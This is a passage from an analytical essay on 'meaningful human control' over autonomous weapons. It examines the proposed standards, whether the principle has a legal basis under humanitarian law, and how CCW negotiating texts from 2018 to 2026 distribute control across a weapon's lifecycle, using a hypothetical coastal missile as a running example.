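Governments have tried to break the term into parts. The United Nations report lists elements of human control that states considered necessary. People should:

- know enough about the weapon and the circumstances of its use to comply with international law;
- be able to exercise as much judgment as international humanitarian law demands;
- be able to restrict what the weapon does and what it may attack;
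- be able to limit how long, where and on what scale it operates;
- be able to change its objective or mission;
- be able to interrupt it or switch it off.

The Secretary-General was summarising submissions, so the list is not binding, and the report also records the view that a single standard would not be appropriate. Still, the list gives a reviewer much more guidance than the phrase alone. The coastal missile clearly fails the last two tests, because nobody can change its mission or switch it off after launch. The engineers can meet the tests about limits, although the list gives no figures for how long a search may last or how wide an area it may cover.

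Other elements raise the same difficulty in a different form. A reviewer who did not know how much control was meaningful must now decide how much information is sufficient. The element on judgment would not help Berg and Silva resolve their original dispute, since they disagreed about what international humanitarian law requires. Zamani, whose essay for the Lieber Institute favours human control as a structural framework, similarly criticises this element for leaving it unclear whether it refers only to existing rules or also to new ones.

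Zamani also objected that the list mixes legal compliance with technical features and takes too little account of differences between weapons. Some munitions cannot be recalled once they are active, yet it is relatively easy to hold someone accountable for them because a person activated them. If every element were compulsory, the list would rule out the MU90 torpedo, which has no connection to its operator after launch. Finland took a softer view in its submission, arguing that meaningful human involvement does not always require a constant connection, as long as compliance with the law is otherwise ensured. So governments that agree on the general headings may still disagree about whether a missile without a data link can meet the standard.

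### Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded model

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, use three common arguments against autonomous weapons to identify the roles they want people to keep. The fail-safe role addresses the concern that the weapons cannot comply with the rules that protect civilians, and the accountability role addresses the concern that nobody may be to blame for a machine's decision. The moral role rests on the view that letting a machine decide who lives is an affront to human dignity. Control is meaningful if people fill all three roles, so there is now a standard for applying the word.

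Their model uses if-then rules to match the mission, the place and the way the weapon works to one of five levels of human control, adapted from Sharkey's scheme.

| Level | Who does what | Where the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | The program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| 3 | The program selects and a person must approve | Against objectives that planners identified in advance, or in structured settings where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
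| 4 | The program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | In defence of sites or vehicles with people in them, as with Phalanx |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States may allow less human control only under exceptions they have agreed internationally. Abilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or operating in a swarm, are reasons for the higher levels of human control.

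Without a data link, the coastal missile is at level 5, and the model excludes it. Cutting the flight to 20 minutes would have satisfied Silva, but the model would still exclude the missile because nobody approves the target. If the engineers add a link that lets the crew veto an attack, the missile moves to level 4, where its acceptability is open to dispute. The ministry could say that a missile guarding an inhabited coast defends a site with people in it. A critic could reply that the exception was meant for guns that shoot down incoming rockets, not for a six-hour hunt for crewed vessels.

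Some questions therefore still require judgment, including what counts as a structured setting and whether an officer who approves a target has really considered it. The exceptions also require judgment, but the model has an advantage here because negotiators would decide on them once, for a whole class of weapons and in view of other governments. No ministry could decide alone in favour of a missile it already wanted. The answer would still depend on who decided, but those deciding would no longer all have the same interest in the result.

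The role based on dignity is the most disputable part. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* objects that delegates invoke human dignity without defining it, and asks whether indiscriminate bombardment by people is always preferable to a machine's targeted strike that would kill far fewer civilians. Someone who answers no can still accept that people should act as a fail-safe and be accountable, but has less reason to insist on levels 1 and 2 as the default. The model helps locate this moral disagreement but does not resolve it.

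Later work lists many of the same requirements. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* sorts those in the literature into awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon to a target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. Different attempts to define the concept repeatedly include information, limits, predictability and accountability, which suggests that people's understanding of it overlaps a fair amount, even if they apply it differently.

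### Judging control before purchase

Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted any treaty on human control to contain a section on "control by design". It would require designers to give operators understandable information on how the machine processes data, and to explain why it suggests or plans a course of action. An official would then have to assess human control over the weapon before it had a mission.

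In one way this makes the judgment harder. The committee on the bombing of Yugoslavia knew which bridge the crew had attacked and roughly how many seconds they had to react. The official has to assess every use that the armed forces can be expected to make of the missile, and those uses change over time. UNIDIR pointed out that people have always used weapons in ways and places the designers did not intend, and doubted that restrictions to particular environments would hold. For example, an earlier version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only find its targets by itself, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let a person pick out the target with a laser. If trained experts do not agree about proportionality, officials who must also imagine the attacks are unlikely to agree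 either.

But officials can turn some of the judgment into specifications, which are much easier to check. For example, they could require the coastal missile to disarm itself within 20 minutes of launch, without any signal from the crew. Testers can time this in heat, in cold and while someone jams the electronics. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successful trials in a row would be only about 5%, so 300 successes would be good evidence of a lower rate, at least in conditions like those of the tests. Berg and Silva would read the result the same way whatever their values. They might still disagree about whether 20 minutes is the right limit, but they would have that argument once, before the contract, and the supplier would know what to build.

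Another requirement is that the commander must understand the situation well enough to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. No test before purchase can verify this, because it depends on the commander, the information available on the day of an attack and a target that nobody has identified yet. Testers could still measure how well trained crews understand the missile by showing them a series of simulated coastlines, asking them to predict which vessels it would attack and counting the correct answers. A poor score would be a good reason to reject the missile or its display, but even a high score would leave open whether the crews would understand the waters off a real port in wartime.

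Ministries may specify only what they can measure and call the result meaningful human control. The 20-minute limit is worth having, but a commander can comply with it and still launch the missile at a crowded strait.

Checks are also easier for the buyer than for anyone else. UNIDIR asked how one could verify that a weapon beyond the range of communication had stopped operating autonomously, and whether armed forces might reactivate a system each time its limit expired. The navy can inspect its own missile's software and write its own launch orders, but a neighbouring state can do neither and would learn little from looking at the hardware. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* notes that a remotely piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous one would differ in their software but could look identical from outside.

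## The objection that the principle has no legal basis

Even a precise definition of meaningful human control would not make it law. Governments could agree on every element in the United Nations list and still be free to ignore it until they accepted it as an obligation. Some critics therefore object to the principle on a ground that has nothing to do with vagueness. Their argument runs as follows:

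1. A requirement binds states only if it has a legal source. This is usually a treaty or custom, meaning a general practice that states follow because they believe the law demands it.
2. The case for meaningful human control rests on human dignity, public conscience or national policy, and none of these is a legal source.
3. Meaningful human control is therefore not a legal requirement.

The argument is incomplete because step 2 describes only the reasons that supporters give. People often give moral reasons for rules that are also law, such as the ban on killing prisoners. The conclusion follows only if the law contains no source for the principle, so a critic has to examine the law and show that it contains none.

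If the search finds nothing, a government that deploys the coastal missile without a data link breaks no separate rule about human control, although it must still obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. States may still adopt such a rule, and doing so might be wise. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2016), its statement to the April meeting, treated existing law and the case for a new rule as separate questions. It said that humanity might well insist on human decisions to kill "regardless of whether or not such systems are lawful".

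Wareham's account of that meeting does not name any state that raised the objection, but governments later took positions closer to it. Acheson (2017) reported in *Losing control* that in November 2017 France argued that existing law was sufficient and asked why states should codify ethical rules beyond it. In 2025 Russia said that a similar term for human control had no general relation to international law.

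### Rules for people who attack

The obvious place to look for a legal basis is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon" an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off their plans if the expected harm would be excessive. These duties fall on people. The organisation Article 36 (2015) told the Geneva talks that machines do not make "legal judgements", because computation differs from human deliberation. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, a 2018 article in the *Oslo Law Review*, likewise argues that the law obliges the person who uses the machine, not the machine.

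On 13 April 2016, two delegations relied on this feature of the law. According to Wareham, Norway said that many core rules "presume presence of human judgment in the decision-making process". Brazil said that Additional Protocol I seemed to concern actions by human beings, and questioned its relevance to machines.

These remarks sound alike but lead to different conclusions. If the rules presume human judgment, a weapon that removes it may leave a commander unable to comply, so existing law already restricts the weapon. If the rules do not fit machines, the law may have a gap that only a new rule can fill. Norway has since told the Group of Governmental Experts that humanitarian law already limits the use of these weapons. It has also supported proposals to prohibit some of them and regulate the rest.

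Almost everyone in the debate accepts that legal duties fall on people, but they disagree about what follows. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC told the Group in 2017 that compliance requires a direct link between a human operator's intention and the outcome of an attack. She thought it might also require constant supervision and a way to cancel the mission. By 2019 the ICRC was warning that combatants could lose the ability to make the judgments the rules require in each context. But it saw this as raising the question of whether states needed new rules, which suggests it did not think existing law had settled the matter.

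The counter-argument is that a duty on a person does not determine which tools the person may use. The commander who launches the coastal missile decides upon an attack and carries the duties in Article 57, whatever the software does afterwards. States can write a requirement for control into a treaty when they want one. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, for example, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, but Additional Protocol I contains no such sentence about weapons. In 2016 the United States told the Geneva meeting that humanitarian law "does not prohibit autonomy" and that autonomy could often improve respect for the law. France said that nobody could regard the development and use of autonomous weapons as intrinsically contrary to humanitarian law. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* records both statements.

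On this view the law regulates results and conduct. Attackers must direct force at military objectives and take feasible precautions, but may choose how. The law professor Marco Sassòli suggested a suitable standard in 2014, when he said that a system must recognise wounded soldiers "not like God would do, but like a human being would". If the missile distinguishes landing craft from ferries as well as a trained officer does, it is hard to say which part of the rule on distinction it fails.

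This reasoning works less well for proportionality, because that rule judges an attack by the civilian harm reasonably expected from it, not by its result. A commander who reasonably expected no civilian harm has complied even if a bus then drove into the blast. Somebody must form that expectation and know enough to do so. At the 2016 meeting Kimberley Trapp, an academic, argued from the rules on precautions that the complexity of the battlefield makes human control necessary. Her argument depends on how complex the battlefield is, so it gives much less support to requiring control over a missile in an empty ocean.

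In September 2019 the organisers of a conference in Sanremo, Italy, asked two experts to argue opposing sides of whether existing law requires significant human control. Richard Moyes argued that it does, and Michael Meier, who had given the American opening statement in 2016 but now spoke in a personal capacity, argued that it does not. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Whither the Human in Armed Conflict* (2020) contains a transcript, which the speakers did not revise.

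The moderator described a weapon that circles over a road between an airport and a city, identifies military vehicles by their shape and heat, and attacks them. Some civilian trucks and SUVs look like military vehicles to its sensors. Meier thought the existing principles were sufficient. But when he explained how a commander could use the weapon lawfully, he asked about limits on time and area, the operator's ability to end the engagement, and tests that would convince the commander that the weapon would not target civilian jeeps. Moyes agreed that lawful use was possible, for instance if the commander placed the weapon directly over military vehicles that intelligence had already located.

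Moyes based his legal argument on people's duty to judge each attack, which is why he had told the ICRC meeting in 2016 that an attack needs limits in space and time. On his account, existing law supports limits on how long and how widely a weapon searches, and requires users to understand what it will attack. He also worried about machines reducing people to data points before applying force to them, but he did not see this as a concern "deriving straightforwardly from the rules of IHL", so it needs some other source. Meier said he agreed with most of Moyes's analysis, which he could do without accepting a separate principle of human control.

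### Command and state responsibility

In their 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch and IHRC looked for precedents elsewhere in international law. One is command responsibility, under which a commander may be criminally liable for crimes by subordinates. The commander must have had effective control over them, known or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. A commander cannot punish a missile and may be unable to prevent what it does, so Human Rights Watch and IHRC feared that nobody would be liable unless human control were mandatory.

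Human Rights Watch and IHRC found a similar test in the law on state responsibility. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful interference, but that the United States lacked the "effective control" needed to make it responsible for the rebels' own violations. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the court explained that a state must have such control over the specific operation, rather than over the group's actions overall. They compared this to the demand for human control over each attack instead of over a whole campaign.

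The comparison shows that judges can work with a concept of control, which partly answers those who call it too subjective for law. It is much weaker evidence of a duty to exercise control, because in both doctrines control is a condition for blame. The United States escaped responsibility for the contras' abuses because it lacked effective control over them, and that lack of control was not itself a breach of the law. If lawyers applied this reasoning directly to weapons, a lack of control would become an excuse. They would have no reason to apply it to the coastal missile, since a navy is part of the state and the state is responsible for what its navy does.

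Lieutenant Colonel Alan Brown of the British defence ministry told the Group in 2017 that only a change in the law could create an accountability gap, because responsibility would remain with the commander. He seems too confident about criminal liability. A commander who relied on sound tests and launched the missile in good faith may have committed no crime if it hits a ferry. But a gunner whose shell has a hidden defect may also have committed no crime, so the possibility that nobody is criminally liable does not by itself show that the weapon is illegal.

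Human Rights Watch and IHRC did not claim that meaningful human control is already a legal requirement. In arguing for proposed law, they wrote that if it were one, a commander could be liable for using a weapon without such control, even if the weapon caused no unlawful harm.

### Human rights law and dignity

Human rights law comes closer to the principle, and one legal body has used the phrase. In November 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, published a general comment on the right to life. The comment says that police who use advanced technology must "remain personally in control" of the release of force, and that in armed conflict, machine autonomy in selecting human targets "should be subject to meaningful human control". The Commission thus derived the principle from a treaty right five months before the Geneva meeting at which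 critics are said to have found that its premises were not legal.

Still, a general comment is an authoritative interpretation but does not bind states as the Charter does, and the Charter applies only in Africa. The comment also uses "must" for the police but the weaker "should" for armed conflict. Lawyers usually look to humanitarian law to decide whether a killing in war is arbitrary, which leads back to Article 57 and the dispute about what it presumes.

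The case for a legal basis is stronger in policing. Even the U.S. Delegation (2015) told the Geneva talks that human rights law would play "a vital role" in discussions about using LAWS for law enforcement and for border or crowd control. A police force that wants to buy an armed robot may therefore face a legal requirement for human control that a navy buying a missile does not. Human rights law is less helpful for the weapons that CCW parties discuss most, because the CCW deals mainly with armed conflict.

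Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a separate argument from dignity at the April 2016 meeting. He said that autonomous targeting reduces human beings to zeroes and ones in a computer, and that dignity includes taking responsibility for one's actions, which people cannot do without meaningful control. *Out from the shadows* (Acheson, 2016) also reports the American reply that following ethical norms depends less on the nature of a technology than on how people use it.

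The objection is wrong to treat dignity as outside the law, since it appears in the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and underlies many binding treaties. But such a general value does not by itself establish a rule about missiles. People who accept human dignity disagree about whether a soldier suffers a greater indignity when a machine selects the target than when an artillery crew fires at a map reference.

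### The Martens clause

The Martens clause takes its name from a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. The version in Additional Protocol I says that in cases treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants keep the protection of principles derived from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch and IHRC considered the clause relevant because no existing rule specifically addresses weapons without meaningful human control. They argued that humanity requires compassion, which machines cannot feel, so people must take part in selecting targets. Ireland and India mentioned the clause at the 2016 meeting.

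Lawyers have long disagreed about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that custom still applies in cases that treaties do not cover. Others use it to interpret unclear rules in favour of the people those rules protect. Only the broadest reading, under which a weapon can be unlawful simply because it offends humanity or public conscience, would make the clause an independent source for meaningful human control.

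In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the clause undoubtedly still applied and called it an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Yet the court did not derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from it, and could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. If the principles of humanity and public conscience did not settle that question, a court is unlikely to find that they forbid a six-hour flight by a missile with a conventional warhead.

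Critics can also reply that the clause concerns cases that no rule covers, while the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon. This reply is only partly convincing, because those rules mainly protect civilians and do not address whether a machine may choose which enemy soldier to kill. But supporters who rely on that gap must still establish what public conscience dictates. The ICRC reported "a sense of deep discomfort" with weapons beyond human control, but widespread discomfort is far from enough to establish a rule that binds governments that reject it.

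Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who took part in the 2016 meeting, criticised such appeals more generally in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*. He thought that opponents of the weapons had mostly ethical motives, and he extended his complaint about undefined dignity to their talk of the conscience of humanity. He called such terms "vague and grandiose words", a phrase from the French thinker Raymond Aron, because they impress everyone although nobody knows exactly what they mean. He considered them a dead end in an argument, "where reason crosses over into belief". He also found it curious that the panel on ethics included no philosophers.

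This criticism is fair when applied to anyone who wants to derive a precise rule directly from the Martens clause. A weapon reviewer cannot use public conscience to determine whether the missile should search for 20 minutes or six hours. The criticism is less damaging to the principle itself. Jeangène Vilmer writes as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and his concern that a ban might lead to civilian deaths is also a moral premise. Diplomats can also agree on a time limit without first agreeing on what dignity means.

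### Control in earlier weapons law

Human Rights Watch and IHRC acknowledged that no arms treaty had used the phrase "meaningful human control", but they found the idea in several. A Hague convention of 1907 forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. This is their most useful example for acquisition, because a navy that wants to lay such mines can comply only if it buys mines built to do this. The rule also sets a definite time limit, much like the 20-minute limit on flight that Silva wanted for the coastal missile.

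The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. A Claymore mine may therefore be lawful when a soldier fires it and prohibited when it has a tripwire. Concern about control also contributed to the bans on biological and chemical weapons. In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared their use contrary to international law by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions, partly because their effects were "often uncontrollable and unpredictable".

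"Control" means slightly different things in these examples. Someone who releases a germ can choose the time and the first target but cannot contain the effects. The coastal missile has a conventional warhead with familiar effects, but the commander cannot determine which vessel it will hit. Landmines are a closer comparison, since nobody knows in advance who will step on one. But as the United States has pointed out in the Geneva talks, a simple contact mine does not identify anything before it explodes. An autonomous weapon therefore resembles a mine less as it gets better at identifying targets.

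The mine treaties contain particular rules that states adopted for particular weapons. They show that states have treated a lack of control as a reason to make law, but they don't show that a general duty of control already existed. The nearest general rule forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target or whose effects nobody can limit. A 2015 US Air Force manual includes this category, grouping biological and chemical weapons with those "incapable of being controlled". A missile that flew unpredictably across a sea full of ferries might belong in this category, but one that searched a cleared area and seldom made mistakes would not.

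The memorandum's example from environmental law is a better model for a new rule. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to "prevent, reduce and control" marine pollution. Control here is a positive duty rather than a condition for blame, and states created that duty by treaty.

### Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

The history of weapons treaties contradicts a stronger objection, that a principle with moral premises is unfit to become law at all. In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol prohibiting lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Soldiers were allowed to kill enemy soldiers, as they still are, so the amount of harm cannot fully explain the ban. Many people found deliberate blinding abhorrent. Whether or not the older rule against unnecessary suffering already covered these lasers, the protocol gave its parties a clear prohibition.

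States also acted early. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) points to the protocol as a pre-emptive ban that came out of an earlier CCW expert group. China cited the same precedent in December 2016, when it called for a legally binding instrument on the use of LAWS. Davis, Boulanin and colleagues note in *Humanitarian arms control regimes* that China was the first permanent member of the Security Council to argue for new international law on fully autonomous weapons.

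The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are equally hard to reconcile with the idea that only legal premises count. Both preambles refer to the role of public conscience in furthering the principles of humanity, which is language that Jeangène Vilmer dismissed. They also invoke established legal principles, so the treaties rest on both legal and non-legal premises. In its statement to the April 2016 meeting, Human Rights Watch recalled also hearing that existing law was sufficient for landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. States still saw a benefit in additional law.

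Earlier weapons bans differ from a requirement for meaningful human control. Brazil remarked in 2016 that previously banned weapons had existed for decades and had known effects, which was true of landmines but much less so of blinding lasers. A ban on cluster munitions covers a physical object that an inspector can recognise, while meaningful human control is a relation between people and a machine. These differences are a good reason to draft a treaty carefully, but they do not affect whether a moral premise can support one.

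These precedents also show the limits of moral agreement. Governments negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside the CCW after its consensus process had failed to produce adequate rules. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, so neither treaty binds them.

### The exchange of 28 May 2025

Diplomats argued about the legal status of human control at an online consultation of the Group of Governmental Experts on 28 May 2025. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired it, had asked about "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the phrase then in the draft text. The following account is from Varella (2025), *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*.

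The United States objected that this was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. It said that joining judgment and control in a single standard would leave even more room for different interpretations. It wanted the Group to set out existing legal requirements in detail instead, with measures to implement them.

Austria replied that the term was not "too far away" from existing law, citing Article 57(2) and Rule 19. It also argued that new technology justified a new concept, and that states had developed humanitarian law in this way before, for example in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It said that nothing prohibited states from doing so and that developing the law was their job.

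Rule 19 of the ICRC's study of customary law is headed "Control during the execution of attacks". Like part of Article 57(2), it concerns cancelling or suspending an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. It is probably the best existing basis for demanding a data link. A shell lands within seconds or minutes, but much can become apparent during a missile's six-hour flight, and a commander with no link cannot act on it. However, Rule 19 requires only what is feasible. If the missile has no link, cancelling the attack is not feasible, and the rule does not expressly oblige anyone to buy a missile that has one.

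The United States replied that no rule of this kind had developed in treaty or custom. Australia accepted the term "human control" as a compromise, but agreed that control was a means of complying with the law and not a separate legal requirement. Britain conceded that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human control, but considered it essential for compliance.

Berg and Silva disagreed over the unmanned boat on empty ocean because one saw human control as a means and the other as a requirement. A navy that treats control as only a means can do without most of it where no civilian is at risk.

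The evidence on custom favours the American position. Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least 28 states that had mentioned human control at the 2014 and 2015 expert meetings, and at least a dozen that called it necessary. But custom depends on states believing that the law already requires something, and several supporters described a moral duty instead. Chile called human control an "ethical imperative", and Germany considered it indispensable from a moral perspective. Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) reports that some states at the April meeting thought human control was critical to lawfulness but did not agree on how much or what kind. In 2025 Israel, Russia and the United States all opposed the proposed term. A general rule is difficult to find when the content of the practice is unsettled and leading military powers reject it.

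None of this refutes Austria's other answer. According to Varella, the United States disputed that the standard was already law and that it would bring clarity, but did not dispute that states have the power to create it. The organisation Article 36 reminded the meeting that the CCW is a structure for making law.

There is still a respectable reason to insist on the distinction. If a consensus text stated that existing law required this form of control, governments could later cite it against states that had never accepted a new obligation. Some supporters of regulation also have reason to maintain the distinction. Mexico, for example, said it would rather agree on specific rules for the new technology than impose a common understanding of existing rules.

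### What a weapon reviewer can enforce

Reviewers under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I can only apply existing law, so whether they can apply the principle depends on what kind of rule it is.

| Basis for requiring human control | Whom it binds | What it means for the coastal missile |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules on attacks | All states | Reviewers can insist on whatever control lawful use requires, such as limits on area and time |
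| A separate duty of human control in existing law | All states that the duty covers, if it exists | Reviewers must reject the missile if it lacks enough control, even for empty ocean |
| A new treaty | States that join | The same, with the treaty's own standard |
| National policy | The state that adopts it | The ministry can refuse to buy the missile although it is lawful |

On present evidence, Berg is right that existing law contains no separate duty. Silva has a good case that the existing rules require a commander to know more at launch than a long, unsupervised search allows, at least near civilian shipping. Silva could also appeal to the Martens clause, which is part of the Protocol and which the ICRC's 2006 guide advises reviewers to consider. But a colleague in another country who reads the clause narrowly would find no enforceable rule in it.

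A new treaty would change the reviewers' task without any amendment to the Protocol, because they already have to consider every rule of international law that applies to their state. The treaty would not need to mention procurement. If it forbade the use of weapons without meaningful human control, and the navy could not use the missile with such control, the reviewers would have to find the missile's use prohibited. A treaty that also banned production and transfer, as the Mine Ban Treaty does, would stop such a weapon earlier and apply to the companies and foreign governments that might supply it.

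National policy does not need a basis in international law, so the objection does not apply to it. The Netherlands and the Pentagon both adopted their rules on human control or judgment without a treaty. A ministry may reject a lawful missile because it costs too much or because the commander would know too little about what it would hit, though it cannot make other states do the same.

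## How negotiated texts since 2017 spread human control over a weapon's life

A treaty on human control would give weapon reviewers a rule to apply, but the Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017, has not written one. It has produced several reports, a list of principles and, in September 2026, a set of elements for an instrument whose legal nature is still undecided. Because the Group adopts its reports by consensus, their wording shows what every participating government was willing to accept. Governments agreed fairly early that people can influence an attack long before it happens, but they had much more trouble with the word "control".

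### The stages in the 2018 report

Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, who chaired the Group in its first two years, showed delegates a diagram, the "sunrise slide", of the points in a weapon's life where people interact with it. The *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2018) lists six of these touch points in order: political direction before development begins; research and development; testing and certification; deployment, with training and command; use, with the possibility of aborting an attack; and assessment after use.

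The list has no stage for buying the weapon, although some delegations had suggested an additional first stage, which could consist of national policies on weapons development or "the actual decision to procure weapons". Gill recorded their suggestion in an annexed summary for which he alone was responsible. The Group's own conclusions make political direction the first stage instead.

The conclusions attach several duties to the stages, usually with qualifications. States must review weapons under development "as applicable". They must develop procedures to certify weapons for all likely uses, but only "where feasible and appropriate". People must remain responsible for the use of force, and where possible this "could extend" to intervening in a weapon's operation. A navy could buy the coastal missile, with its six-hour flight and no data link, without contradicting any of this. The purchase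 would be harder to reconcile with Gill's summary, in which delegations stressed that armed forces must keep a communication link with the weapon, even an intermittent one.

The summary also addresses the worry that nobody will be responsible if many people share control. It asserts that distributing control across the touch points "does not mean a dilution of responsibility", because accountability connects them all. The Patriot case, in which the army had not explained known faults to the crews, is a reason to doubt that this holds automatically.

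A line on Gill's diagram indicated that national frameworks could cover every touch point, while international regulation might be more limited. The report does not specify which stages international rules would leave out, but design and procurement seem most likely, since governments disclose so little about them.

### The guiding principles of 2019

The 2018 report contained ten "possible guiding principles". The Group added an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's parties adopted the list that November. Under the new principle, (c), human-machine interaction "should ensure" that any use of the weapon would comply with international law. This interaction can take different forms and occur "at various stages of the life cycle", and its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

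"Interaction" is no stronger than the 2016 phrase "appropriate human involvement", since anyone who presses a button interacts with a machine. But the principle gives the human role a purpose, compliance with the law, which the earlier phrase did not. This helps a reviewer like Berg, who sees human control as a means of compliance, more than it helps Silva, who wants control even over an unmanned boat on an empty ocean, where the navy might comply with the law with very little interaction.

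A separate principle, (e), covers reviews, in which states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. It repeats much of Article 36 of Additional Protocol I and does not mention human control. Under principle (f), states "developing or acquiring" weapons of this kind should consider physical security, hacking, and the risks of terrorist acquisition and proliferation. A ministry could follow this principle carefully without asking whether its own commanders would be able to control the weapon.

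Richard Moyes reviewed each principle for the organisation Article 36 in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). He found principle (c) useful, but "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Its reference to operational context implied that at least some of the interaction should happen when people can take that context into account. But "context" could mean a particular operation, or merely that the armed forces will use the system at sea. On the broader reading, an official who bought the coastal missile for use at sea would already have considered its context.

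Moyes thought that (e) added nothing of value. It opens with "in accordance with States' obligations", so it also does not suggest that the full duty to review weapons binds states that have not joined the Protocol. He was more hopeful about (g), which calls for risk assessments during design, development, testing and deployment, because it is not tied to one treaty. These assessments could cover sources of unpredictability and harm that accumulates over many attacks, as well as illegality.

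Moyes's most serious criticism concerned accountability. An institution might authorise a system with so much freedom of action that the commander is formally accountable for results no commander could reasonably be held responsible for. As governments get used to such systems, responsibility and accountability could be spread so widely that they no longer fall on anyone. He saw British and Australian papers heading that way, with bureaucratic mechanisms "none of which actually answer the central questions". This contradicts the reassurance in Gill's summary. Moyes has the better argument, at least until governments can show who answers for a decision at each stage.

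The principles were meant to guide the Group's later work, and the text affirmed them without prejudice to future discussions. France and Germany nevertheless presented them as part of a political declaration, through an initiative called the Alliance for Multilateralism. Moyes suspected that this let the two governments argue that they had delivered the declaration they promised, although the content was the same.

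According to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), some delegations still questioned whether a focus on "human control" was useful when people interpreted it so differently. Many others considered meaningful human control necessary to comply with the law. Delegations disagreed about real-time supervision, and some pointed out that many existing weapons do not allow it.

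The summary also records the view that human judgement must be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. An official's approval of the coastal missile five years before an attack could not meet that condition, however good the tests were.

### The draft of December 2025

In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the Group the more ambitious task of formulating, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the work, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains formulations on which the Group had provisionally reached consensus, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was.

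Some provisions use "shall" or "must" and others "should". The strongest wording about acquisition is in the prohibitions. States "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, though they may keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. This would stop a ministry from buying a weapon that was unlawful in every use, but the test is easy to pass. The coastal missile passes because the navy could use it lawfully over open water far from any ferry.

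Another provision is much closer to the 2016 proposal. Under it, states should "ensure there is context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle". A weapon's lifecycle includes its acquisition, so this would apply human control to procurement. However, the wording is only "should", and the draft doesn't define control outside an attack, so a ministry might think it had complied by appointing a senior official to sign the contract.

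The provisions on design are a little more specific. Engineers would have to take the draft's prohibitions and measures "into account", but they could consider a data link and still leave it out. States should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. They should also provide understandable displays and take steps against automation bias.

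For weapons that already exist, states should review changes with a "significant impact" on how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. In March 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for "significant" to be removed because it thought the word would permit too much. A navy that added converted fishing boats to the missile's target description could hardly call the change minor. But if a software update slightly loosened how closely a boat had to match the description, the ministry would have more room to decide that no review was necessary.

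The draft is oddly weak on new weapons. It provides that states "should" conduct legal reviews, although most states already have a duty to do so under the Protocol. The draft presents its measures as additional to existing obligations, so it does not weaken that duty, but a reader who did not know the Protocol might think reviews were optional. Stop Killer Robots pointed out the existing duty and argued that a binding instrument should make all the provisions for preventing harm legal requirements.

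States should also test weapons, including through realistic simulations, and give commanders and operators suitable training and instructions. The aim is for them to understand what the weapons can do and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use of weapons, which it describes as "needed to ensure" compliance with international law. It says states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, but gives no figures. States should also ensure that the weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" that they destroy or disable themselves. The missile could therefore meet this requirement without a data link if it disarmed itself at the end of its flight. The requirement is more lenient than the 2024 United Nations list of elements, under which people should be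 able to interrupt a weapon or switch it off.

By July 2026, in den Bosch had turned the rolling text into a draft report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to preserve most of the draft. It called for testing in realistic and variable environments, which is more demanding than the simulations in the December version. It also required that the weapons' functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC considered these requirements essential to making human control meaningful.

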